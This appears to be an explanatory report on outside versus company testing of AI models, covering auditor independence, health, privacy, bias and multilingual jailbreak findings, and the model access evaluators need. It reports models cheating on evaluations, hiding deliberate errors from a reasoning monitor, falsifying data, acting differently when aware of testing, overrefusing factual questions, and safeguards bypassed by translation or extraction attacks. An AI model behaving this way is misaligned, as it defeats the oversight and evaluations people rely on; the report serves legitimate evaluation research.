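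Close ties make the risk worse. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared funders and former AI company staff across the organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the employment check in the Forum's AEF-1 standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps are good reasons to tighten the standard, but they don't show that any particular evaluator's finding is wrong.

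METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is some counterevidence. METR says that OpenAI reviewed its report for confidential information and that the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. Still, this rested on an informal understanding, and another evaluator might not get the same treatment.

A company is less able to deflect criticism with a university study of a released model, because it did not commission the study and cannot cite it at the launch. But academics have ties to companies too. Hatheway notes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector and that those who stay in universities often depend on companies for computing power, which influences the questions they ask. A pending job offer from a company could make a doctoral student as cautious about criticizing it as a paid consultant would be.

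Any tester can make a report harder to misuse by stating how long the work took, what it didn't cover and, as Transluce has promised to do at OpenAI, what access the company refused. A company could still quote only the favorable sentence, but others could check the report to see what that sentence omits.

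## Do outside testers find failures that companies miss?

Companies and outside researchers publish tests of rather different things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 reports that developers released with new models to 248 later sources. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and the remaining 20 came from developers who had tested other companies' models alongside their own.

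The researchers rated how much detail each source gave on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A subject scored 0 if a report left it out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to make sense of the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Even on the subject with the narrowest gap, the odds of a higher rating were about nine times as high for an outside evaluation as for a developer's report.

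These averages probably exaggerate the difference. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside papers on each subject and kept only the peer-reviewed ones. They apparently scored each paper only on the subjects it covered, since an average of 2.64 would be out of reach if a paper on bias also got a zero for ignoring carbon emissions. Company reports did get zeros for the subjects they skipped. The averages therefore mostly compare how well outsiders document the tests they choose to run with how much of a fixed list developers cover.

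The comparison also measures what developers publish, which may be less than they know. The researchers interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said that companies leave out environmental costs to avoid looking bad. Some of the failures that outsiders report may therefore be ones that companies knew about but did not publish, rather than ones they missed. Making those failures public is still valuable to a hospital choosing a chatbot.

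Outside testers also miss things. They cannot measure the electricity a company uses for training. They have published almost nothing on data and moderation labor, and only 8 percent of developers' release reports mention it. Most of their tests cover popular American models, with Chinese models second. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because those dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether companies or outside testers are better at finding catastrophic risks.

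### Health advice

OpenAI's own medical benchmark, HealthBench, already included emergency triage when the Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health. The company may have missed the asthma failures, or it may have seen similar failures and considered them acceptable.

The test's format makes this harder to judge. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used their own asthma case to test five other commercial models. Three of the models each recommended emergency care in all 25 of their prose answers, but none of the three chose the correct letter more than 6 times in 25 when the format was multiple choice. The physician who audited the later replication also doubted that the patient in Mount Sinai's asthma case, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department.

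Another Mount Sinai result is harder to dismiss. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to the American suicide and crisis hotline. They wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without objective findings such as laboratory results, and ran each of the 14 cases in 16 variants, for 224 answers. The banner never appeared in ten of the cases. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 answers when the patient described only symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal laboratory results. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

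This finding holds even if physicians disagree about how urgent a case is, because the banner either appears or it doesn't, and normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The test shows that the safeguard was erratic, but seven scenarios are too few to show how often it fails in ordinary use.

OpenAI's public replies were brief. It told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health was open to a limited number of users while safety work continued, although Ramaswamy and colleagues describe a product that had reached millions. In a news release quoted by Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI said the feature "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Neither statement explains the missing banners. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to a different health study because the researchers had tested an older version with problems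 it had since corrected. The objection is fair with respect to the current product, but people had also been using the older version.

Other researchers have found weak crisis responses. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a blinded study, compared three chatbots using 90 answers from each about depression in older people. ChatGPT under-triaged 10 percent of the time, Gemini 16 percent and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, 22 percent. The researchers scored 30 of each chatbot's answers for a complete crisis response, which ChatGPT gave 12 times, Gemini 8 times and Doubao 4 times. A second team using different cases had found a similar weakness in ChatGPT, so the Mount Sinai result is less likely to be an accident of one team's prompts.

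Some health tests find few failures. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service. Both chatbots sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department, while the official checker recommended a call with a nurse for one of them, a sudden form of glaucoma. Five cases are very few, but most chatbot tests don't include a comparison with an existing service. That comparison matters because a chatbot that misses some emergencies could still be better than what patients use now.

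### Privacy

In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested the long-term memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. The researchers, from the University of California, Irvine, and the University of Alabama, invented two users with unusual personal details, so if a chatbot later repeated a detail, it had almost certainly remembered it. Across about 3,800 conversations, they compared what each chatbot could recall with the list of memories it showed users, and checked again after deleting everything.

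On average, the visible list contained about 20 percent less information than the chatbot had stored. Deletion removed much of the information, but all five chatbots still disclosed some afterwards, including details about health and self-harm. In a separate trial where Gemini could send email on the user's behalf, 31.9 percent of the details tested leaked to the recipient.

These percentages are rough estimates because the study used only two invented users, but the finding about deletion is still serious. A user who presses "delete" expects the information to be gone and can't easily check. The companies may already have known about the problem, since Jarin and colleagues cite earlier complaints from users that chatbots had recalled deleted information.

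Models can also leak their training data. Researchers showed in 2023 that an early ChatGPT could reproduce some of it word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether newer commercial models would reproduce whole books. The team, from Stanford and Yale, measured near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = length of the long passages that closely match the book ÷ length of the book

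Short matches don't count, because a model could produce a common phrase by chance. These are the team's best results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Harry Potter was an extreme case. The team tried 11 books still under copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than a tenth of the text.

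The team reported its findings to all four companies on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its own app, though Ahmed and colleagues do not say that their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some systems.

The companies already knew that models can memorize text, since they had built safeguards against it. But the public had not known how much text could leak. This mattered in court because, as Ahmed and colleagues note, two American judges had recently pointed to a lack of good evidence that the models in their cases could reproduce substantial parts of the plaintiffs' books.

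Outsiders can also raise questions that hired testers did not consider. In August 2026, Anthropic let some external researchers study data on how people use Claude, through a tool that groups and summarizes conversations. A third-party audit that Anthropic commissioned could not identify any users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that the audit overlooked one kind of attacker, a researcher in the program, or someone they know, who sets out to extract private information. Such an attack might take too much effort to be practical, so the danger may be small. But the hired auditors could do everything the company asked and still not test for it.

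### Bias

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this method to 14 models, with 24,024 paired job postings for each. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, strongly favored White and male applicants. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored Black applicants. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant preference by race or sex.

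So an audit of GPT-3.5-turbo is almost no guide to the bias of OpenAI's current models, and might even be misleading about its direction. It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI missed these biases, because the change over time is consistent with the company measuring them all along or learning about them from outsiders.

An audit's result can depend as much on its design as on the model. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. They chose their main test before collecting data and planned 36 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, that many comparisons would produce 1.8 false alarms on average (36 × 0.05) even if no model were biased. After they corrected for this, none was significant.

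Vohra and Ravikiran followed up a published finding that models rated certain applicants higher. They found an advantage in the same direction but only about half as large. Listing a candidate first helped as much as any demographic difference they measured. The models also recognized openly designed audits nearly every time, which may have affected their answers.

A similar audit, *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), found that seven models chose doctors mainly by ratings and price, with slight preferences for names that suggested a woman or a member of a minority. The models never mentioned these preferences when they explained their choices. A patient couldn't notice them from a single recommendation, and neither could a company that only read its model's explanations. Finding them took many randomized comparisons, which universities are well equipped to run.

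### Less-resourced languages

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful requests into languages with little online text raised the failure rate of GPT-4's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent, as described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that simple translated requests now rarely draw harmful answers from commercial models.

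Some tests still find a gap between languages. According to *LSR* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English but about 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala. The test had only 14 prompts per language, so one answer changes the rate by about 7 percentage points. The gap between English and Igala, roughly 13 refusals against 5, is too wide to be due to chance, but the order of the four African languages could easily change in a larger test.

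*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller gap for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3 percent) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

The largest of these tests came from industry. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), by two Oracle employees, tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated the prompts, which covered subjects that English tests tend to neglect, such as caste and religious hatred. An AI grader classed 18.7 percent of 60,000 answers as unsafe. Rates varied widely by model, with nearly half of the answers classed as unsafe for two small open-weight models and about a fifth for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini.

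Pattnayak and Chowdhuri put more weight on the finding that only 12.8 percent of prompts got the same safety rating in all 12 languages. This sounds worse than it is, because all 12 ratings have to match. If a model's answers in each language independently got the usual rating 84 percent of the time, all 12 would match in only about 12 percent of cases (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12). The AI grader and human reviewers also agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.64), so some of the inconsistency could come from the grader.

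Outside testers have an advantage when they speak a language that nobody on the company's safety team speaks. A team without a Yoruba speaker can translate its English prompts by machine, but it will struggle to judge the answers or think of threats specific to Nigeria. The Oracle test shows that this advantage comes from knowing the language, not from working at a university.

### Failures caught before release

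All of these findings concern models that people could already use. Catching a failure before release prevents more harm, but it requires the company's consent. OpenAI's 2025 account of its external testing lists METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Irregular among the organizations that assessed its models, and no universities. OpenAI says that outside assessments have influenced its release decisions, but it doesn't list which tester found which problem, so the account doesn't show how many failures universities caught and how many vetted evaluators caught.

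Professors have taken part in testing as individuals. Andrew White, for example, was in the group whose findings OpenAI used to retrain GPT-4. OpenAI later asked subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on early versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that did not refuse requests, and to rate how much the models would help a novice. White's group worked on OpenAI's terms, so its findings are evidence that academic expertise helps in testing, but not that academic independence does.

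METR's pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer case of a vetted evaluator reporting a problem early. The model cheated during the test, which made the results hard to interpret. OpenAI released the model anyway, so finding a problem early does not guarantee that the company will fix it before release.

Most public examples come from vetted evaluators, but this is very weak evidence that they are better at finding failures, because independent academics almost never get early access to models. A fair comparison would give both groups the same early model for the same number of weeks.

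### When rivals tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Neither was independent of the industry, and each had a commercial interest in how the other looked. The exercise is still useful because it separates the effect of having a second team test a model from the effect of that team being independent.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini, although errors by an automated grader accounted for the gap in one scenario. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's two models answered more often but made more things up.

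In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including requests about making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

Some of the difference came from the choice of tests. OpenAI said that many of Anthropic's tests resembled its own, but that others covered less familiar topics, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as explaining that no single team can explore every possible test. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, though both companies relaxed some safeguards for the exercise. It therefore learned new things about Claude largely by running different tests, without access to the model's internals.

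The exercise shows that a second team widens the range of tests, but it doesn't show how many of the failures that team finds are new to the company. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, and that it had seen some of the positive results internally. OpenAI has a reason to say this, since it sounds better than admitting surprise, and nobody outside the company can check.

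### Why published failures are weak evidence

In every academic case, a researcher who wants to show that a company missed a failure has to know what the company knew before the report arrived. Companies rarely disclose this, and a system card lists only the tests that a company chose to publish. The company may have missed the failure, known about it and decided that a fix could wait, or known about it and preferred not to tell anyone. A researcher who sends a prompt and gets a bad answer cannot tell which of these happened.

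Published cases are also a selective sample. A team that spends a month testing a chatbot and finds nothing has less to write about, and a journal has less reason to accept the paper. Suppose 50 teams each test a model and five find a failure. If only those five publish, readers see five successes in five attempts when the real rate was one in ten. Teams that find an unusually large effect by luck are also more likely to publish, which could explain why Vohra and Ravikiran found only half the earlier effect.

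Researchers do publish some negative results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no measurable bias in the open-weight models it tested, but limited that finding to the task it tested. Gao and colleagues also reported no bias in GPT-5.4-mini. Nobody knows how many similar results went unpublished.

Even with these doubts, it is very unlikely that companies already knew about everything outsiders have reported. Outsiders have tested many languages, professions and products that a small safety team could not cover in the same depth. The evidence indicates that outsiders find failures that companies have not disclosed, and probably some that companies have not noticed, but it does not support an estimate of how many.

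### A sealed-list study

A study could produce that estimate if companies wrote down what they knew before the outsiders began. Anthropic has already done something similar with a planted flaw. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked teams who did not know the goal to investigate. That design measures whether testers can find a flaw that someone already knows about. To learn whether outsiders find flaws that the company doesn't know about, the study would need the company's real list:

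1. The company records every failure it knows of in one version of a model, with an example and an estimate of how often it happens. It gives the sealed list to a neutral holder and keeps that version available.
2. University teams register their plans and budgets, and agree to report everything, including tests that find nothing.
3. A company team that has not seen the list tests the same version with the same budget and the same number of weeks.
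4. Reviewers who don't know which team made a finding try to reproduce it and rate how serious it is.
5. The holder opens the list, and the reviewers check each confirmed finding against it.

The study needs the company team as a comparison because any extra month of testing is likely to turn up something, and the study might otherwise credit outsiders with the effect of more work. An entry should count as a match only if an engineer could use it to reproduce the specific problem, since one such as "the model sometimes gives poor medical advice" would cover almost any health failure.

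Here is a made-up result in which the company lists 40 flaws and the outsiders confirm 30:

| | Outsiders found it | Outsiders did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's list | 18 | 22 |
| Not on the list | 12 | Unknown |

Twelve of the outsiders' 30 findings, or 40 percent, would be new to the company. With only 30 findings, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 25 to 58 percent, so the study would need to cover several companies or several rounds of testing.

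The table can also be used to estimate roughly how many flaws nobody found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The outsiders found 18 of the 40 listed flaws, or 45 percent. If they also found 45 percent of the unlisted flaws, the 12 unlisted flaws they found would imply about 27 in total, leaving roughly 15 undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious flaws and overlook the obscure ones.

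Companies would have reasons to distort the list. They could pad it with vague entries to make outsiders look redundant, although the matching rule would limit that. They might also leave out serious flaws, because a record that they knew about a danger could become evidence in a lawsuit. To reduce that fear, the holder could publish only the totals at first and keep each unmatched entry confidential until the company had time to fix the flaw.

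## How much access does a valid test need?

Academics have used ordinary accounts or public APIs to find most of the failures they have reported in commercial products. For example, a tester doesn't need access to ChatGPT Health's internals to notice that a crisis banner is missing. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because there may be a failure somewhere the tester couldn't look. How much access a test needs therefore depends on what the tester wants to claim.

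In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get. More of each can reduce false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where it overstates one. When academics test a released product, its safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits can leave them with too few answers for reliable statistics.

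### Seeing past refusals

A grader may mark a model's refusal as a wrong answer, which makes the model look less capable than it is. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, Astra scored 63.3 percent on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. Its score rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. OpenAI treats 80 percent, the score of an expert consensus, as a warning sign.

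That works out to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 that Astra withheld at least in part. Astra would have needed to know 10 of those 16 to reach 80 percent. A tester who relied on the first score could report a false negative. The second score could be a false positive, because Astra may have refused some questions it could not have answered. A "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse, would give a better estimate by attempting all 60. OpenAI uses such a version for its tests of more advanced biological abilities, and gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

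It also helps if testers can switch off the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They can then find out whether the model itself would refuse to give a dangerous answer or whether only the filters prevent it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The raw text, called a chain of thought, can show whether a model failed at a task, declined it or did badly on purpose. Companies often give outsiders only a summary, or nothing. Apollo Research could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. But it had never had the same access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when measuring how often the models mentioned being tested. The UK AI Security Institute was given summaries, but up to 80 percent of them were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

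Reasoning text is also becoming less informative to testers, because models can do more without writing it down. The institute estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve half of the math problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates 15 to 40 minutes for Astra on a wider mix of tasks.

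Astra can also keep things out of its reasoning when told to. OpenAI instructed it to get questions wrong on purpose and hide this from a monitor that read its chain of thought. The monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it hides anything of its own accord. But it does mean that incriminating reasoning is much better evidence of a problem than innocent reasoning is evidence that there isn't one.

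### Output probabilities, worked through

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. Suppose a harmful answer consists of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is:

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001

This is a rare failure, but if a million people asked the question, about 1,000 of them would get the harmful answer.

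A tester with black-box access has to keep asking and wait for it to appear. The chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent when:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

If a model fails in a particular way once in every 1,000 tries on average, a tester who stopped after 100 tries would miss the failure about 90 percent of the time and might report that the model was safe. The tester would need about 96,000 tries to estimate the failure rate to within a fifth of its true value with 95 percent confidence.

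With access to output probabilities, the tester can give the model the question followed by the harmful answer and read all three numbers in one pass. This removes false negatives caused by too few tries. Charnock and colleagues suggest that this access could partly make up for a short testing period, because each run yields more information.

The shortcut works only for that exact wording. If the model had 50 different ways to give the harmful answer, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, it would give one of them 5 percent of the time. A tester who checked a single wording would report 0.1 percent, while one who asked the question 59 times would have a 95 percent chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once. Probabilities are best for measuring known failures, and sampling is better for finding new ones. If the model reasons before answering, each pass also covers only one line of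 reasoning, and a different one could change the probabilities.

A raw probability can also mislead testers about the product. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before choosing one, so a customer might never see an unlikely harmful answer. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that companies generally don't disclose how their products choose tokens. Asking a chatbot how sure it is of a diagnosis doesn't make up for missing probabilities, because the percentage it writes may not match the probability it assigned to the answer.

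### Fine-tuning and internal states

Safety training can suppress an ability without removing it. Fine-tuning the model on a few well-chosen examples may bring the ability back, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do if misused. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves, and the AI Evaluator Forum recommends letting testers fine-tune those models too. The examples must not include the dangerous knowledge being tested for, because the model may learn it during the test, producing a false positive.

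Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Testers can look for patterns in them that correspond to, say, lying or recognizing a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which Claude Mythos Preview expressed awareness of a test in writing 0.8 percent of the time, while its activations showed unspoken awareness 6.5 percent of the time. A tester with only the text would have missed most of these cases.

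Testers who can change what happens inside a model can also measure how far its awareness of being tested distorts a result, which testers with black-box access can only suspect. When OpenAI and Apollo suppressed o3's reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they added such reasoning in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. They needed permission to edit the model's reasoning partway through an answer. Anthropic made a similar change directly to the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some forms of misbehavior increased.

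Most of the public evidence for white-box testing comes from open-weight models or from the companies themselves. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. OpenAI has since let Goodfire study its models' internals, but mainly on behalf of OpenAI's own researchers. White-box access would probably help outsiders too, though how much is still a guess.

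### What the company tells testers

Four kinds of information are useful to a tester:

- **Training data.** Knowing which sensitive topics the company included or filtered out helps testers predict what the model may have learned.
- **The product's setup.** This includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's message, and any tools the model can use.
- **The company's own tests.** Full methods and transcripts can reveal a badly designed test or a result that contradicts the tester's own.
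- **Safeguards.** Details of filters and their error rates show testers where to look for weaknesses, though they would also help an attacker.

Seeing the system prompt can help a tester explain a result. If a model won't discuss a dangerous subject, it may lack the knowledge, or the prompt may contain an instruction not to answer. Most companies keep these prompts secret, and Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few chatbots for which any part is public. An academic comparing two chatbots may therefore be comparing their hidden instructions as much as the models themselves.

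METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the company's own results can matter. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of human work, before a model fails at it half the time. Because the model cheated so often, the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
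| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and a version with fewer restrictions, but it didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the general trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores gave METR more evidence, but they also made its conclusion depend partly on the word of the company whose model it was testing. Anyone who wants a fully independent result would have to rerun OpenAI's tests.

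### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with raw reasoning, helpful-only and partly trained versions, and filters that testers can turn off | System prompt, tools, outline of training topics, statements about company tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models that pose low systemic risk |
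| AL2 | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model chooses tokens, filter responses | Detailed test methods and product settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Viewing and changing internal states, custom forms of fine-tuning, full access to filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps in ability, especially when the release decision depends on the result |

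AL1 provides far more access than a university gets with an ordinary account. A professor who pays for an API has black-box access, but not the helpful-only version, the filter controls or most of the information included in AL1. Some companies have at times offered customers output probabilities and fine-tuning, so a professor might have parts of AL2 while lacking most of AL1.

The paper argues that leading companies could offer AL2 now without serious security risks if they used controls such as keeping the weights on their own servers. It treats AL3 as more experimental, partly because activations can help someone reconstruct a model.

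One kind of access can't always make up for the lack of another. Some hidden behaviors are very hard to find from a model's answers, even if testers have the complete training data. Extensive internal documents are also of little use to testers who don't have enough time to read them.

### Twenty business days

The levels correspond to language in the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must give independent evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources to test for systemic risk. That access includes, "as appropriate", activations, output probabilities, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards.

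A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find qualified ones after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and security procedures, and must be obliged to protect any commercial secrets they see. A PhD or peer-reviewed publications can count as evidence of expertise, so a university group with adequate security could qualify. The company may not store or analyze the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

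The weakness is the word "appropriate", which the Code defines as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. But best practice means whatever AI companies accept as the best way to assess risk, so if they all give outsiders little access, they can more easily argue that little access is appropriate.

The Code is more concrete about time, giving at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to compile the periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed, then spot-checked them. The table uses that list, except for the last row, which comes from OpenAI.

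| Model | Evaluator | Testing or access period | Where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days or three weeks | System card and METR's report, respectively |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | System card |
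| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | System card |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | System card |

All of these periods are shorter than four working weeks, and the three from 2026 are much shorter. The list includes only tests with published lengths, so it may not be typical. A short period doesn't prove that a company broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example of what suits most tests. Still, some of the most capable models so far seem unlikely to need less testing time than usual.

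With a week or so, evaluators can run the tests they already have and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design a new test, fix its bugs and run it again. Apollo Research expected the experiments it needed for Claude Opus 4.6 to take a significant amount of time, and it gave no formal assessment. It did report results for Astra, which falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, putting the rate at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior provided little evidence about the model's alignment.

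### A model that stays the same

Academics who test after release can take four weeks or four months, but only if the model stays the same, and often it doesn't. Companies update their products regularly, sometimes without an announcement, and one name can cover several versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could identify prime numbers. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions are now gone, so no one can rerun that part of the test.

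Changes to a commercial model are a serious problem for academic studies, which take months to design, review and publish. Suppose one team finds in March that a chatbot mishandles 40 of 200 emergencies, and a second team finds in June that it mishandles only 20 of 200. The company may have fixed part of the problem, changed a filter or rewritten the system prompt, or the second team may have graded more leniently. If the March version were still available, the second team could test both versions and grade them the same way. If the March version still did worse, the team would know that the product had improved, though perhaps not which change was responsible.

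Companies' own comparisons between models have the same difficulty. OpenAI warns that the scores for older models in Astra's system card may come from later versions than the ones it first released. It also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores three weeks after release because it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI could rerun the test, but an outsider who found a similar mistake a year later might find the model no longer available.

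Michaelov and colleagues say that a company could largely solve this problem by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping that version available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances that it had not changed. They know of no company that does all of this. Until one does, researchers can at least record the date and version and save every answer. Those records preserve evidence of a failure even though nobody can repeat the test.

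### Can open-weight models stand in?

Researchers can get white-box access to an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and they can keep a copy and rerun the same version years later. This often makes open-weight models a better choice than commercial systems for experiments on how language models work. But explaining why a model behaves as it does may also require its training data or code, which many developers of open-weight models don't release.

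Using an open-weight model to draw conclusions about a particular commercial product is much riskier. The two models can differ in their training data and safety training, and the product may add filters, web search and memory. If GPT-3.5-turbo's hiring bias is a poor predictor of bias in OpenAI's newer models, another company's open-weight model is unlikely to be a better one.

Open-weight models are more useful for finding out how good a test is. Suppose researchers use every available tool to confirm 50 failures in such a model, and black-box tests alone had found 30 of them. The black-box tests would have missed at least 40 percent. The figure might differ for Claude or Gemini, but anyone using the same tests on those models would have some idea of how much they could be missing. A university could do this without a company's permission, although large models need a lot of computing power.

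Sometimes the model people use is itself open-weight. If a hospital runs such a model on its own computers, researchers can examine the same model, and they need only the hospital's cooperation to study its prompts and filters.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument against relying on black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Drawing on that paper, Charnock and colleagues explain that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. This is a particular problem for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Tools that examine the model's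 internals may offer clues about where to look.

Apollo Research makes a related argument about deception, saying that because evaluation awareness can undermine black-box tests, outside evaluators should get whatever access the company's own safety team used. A company could refuse only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked equally well. This standard is sensible because if a company needed to look at a model's activations to trust its own result, outsiders checking that result probably need to as well.

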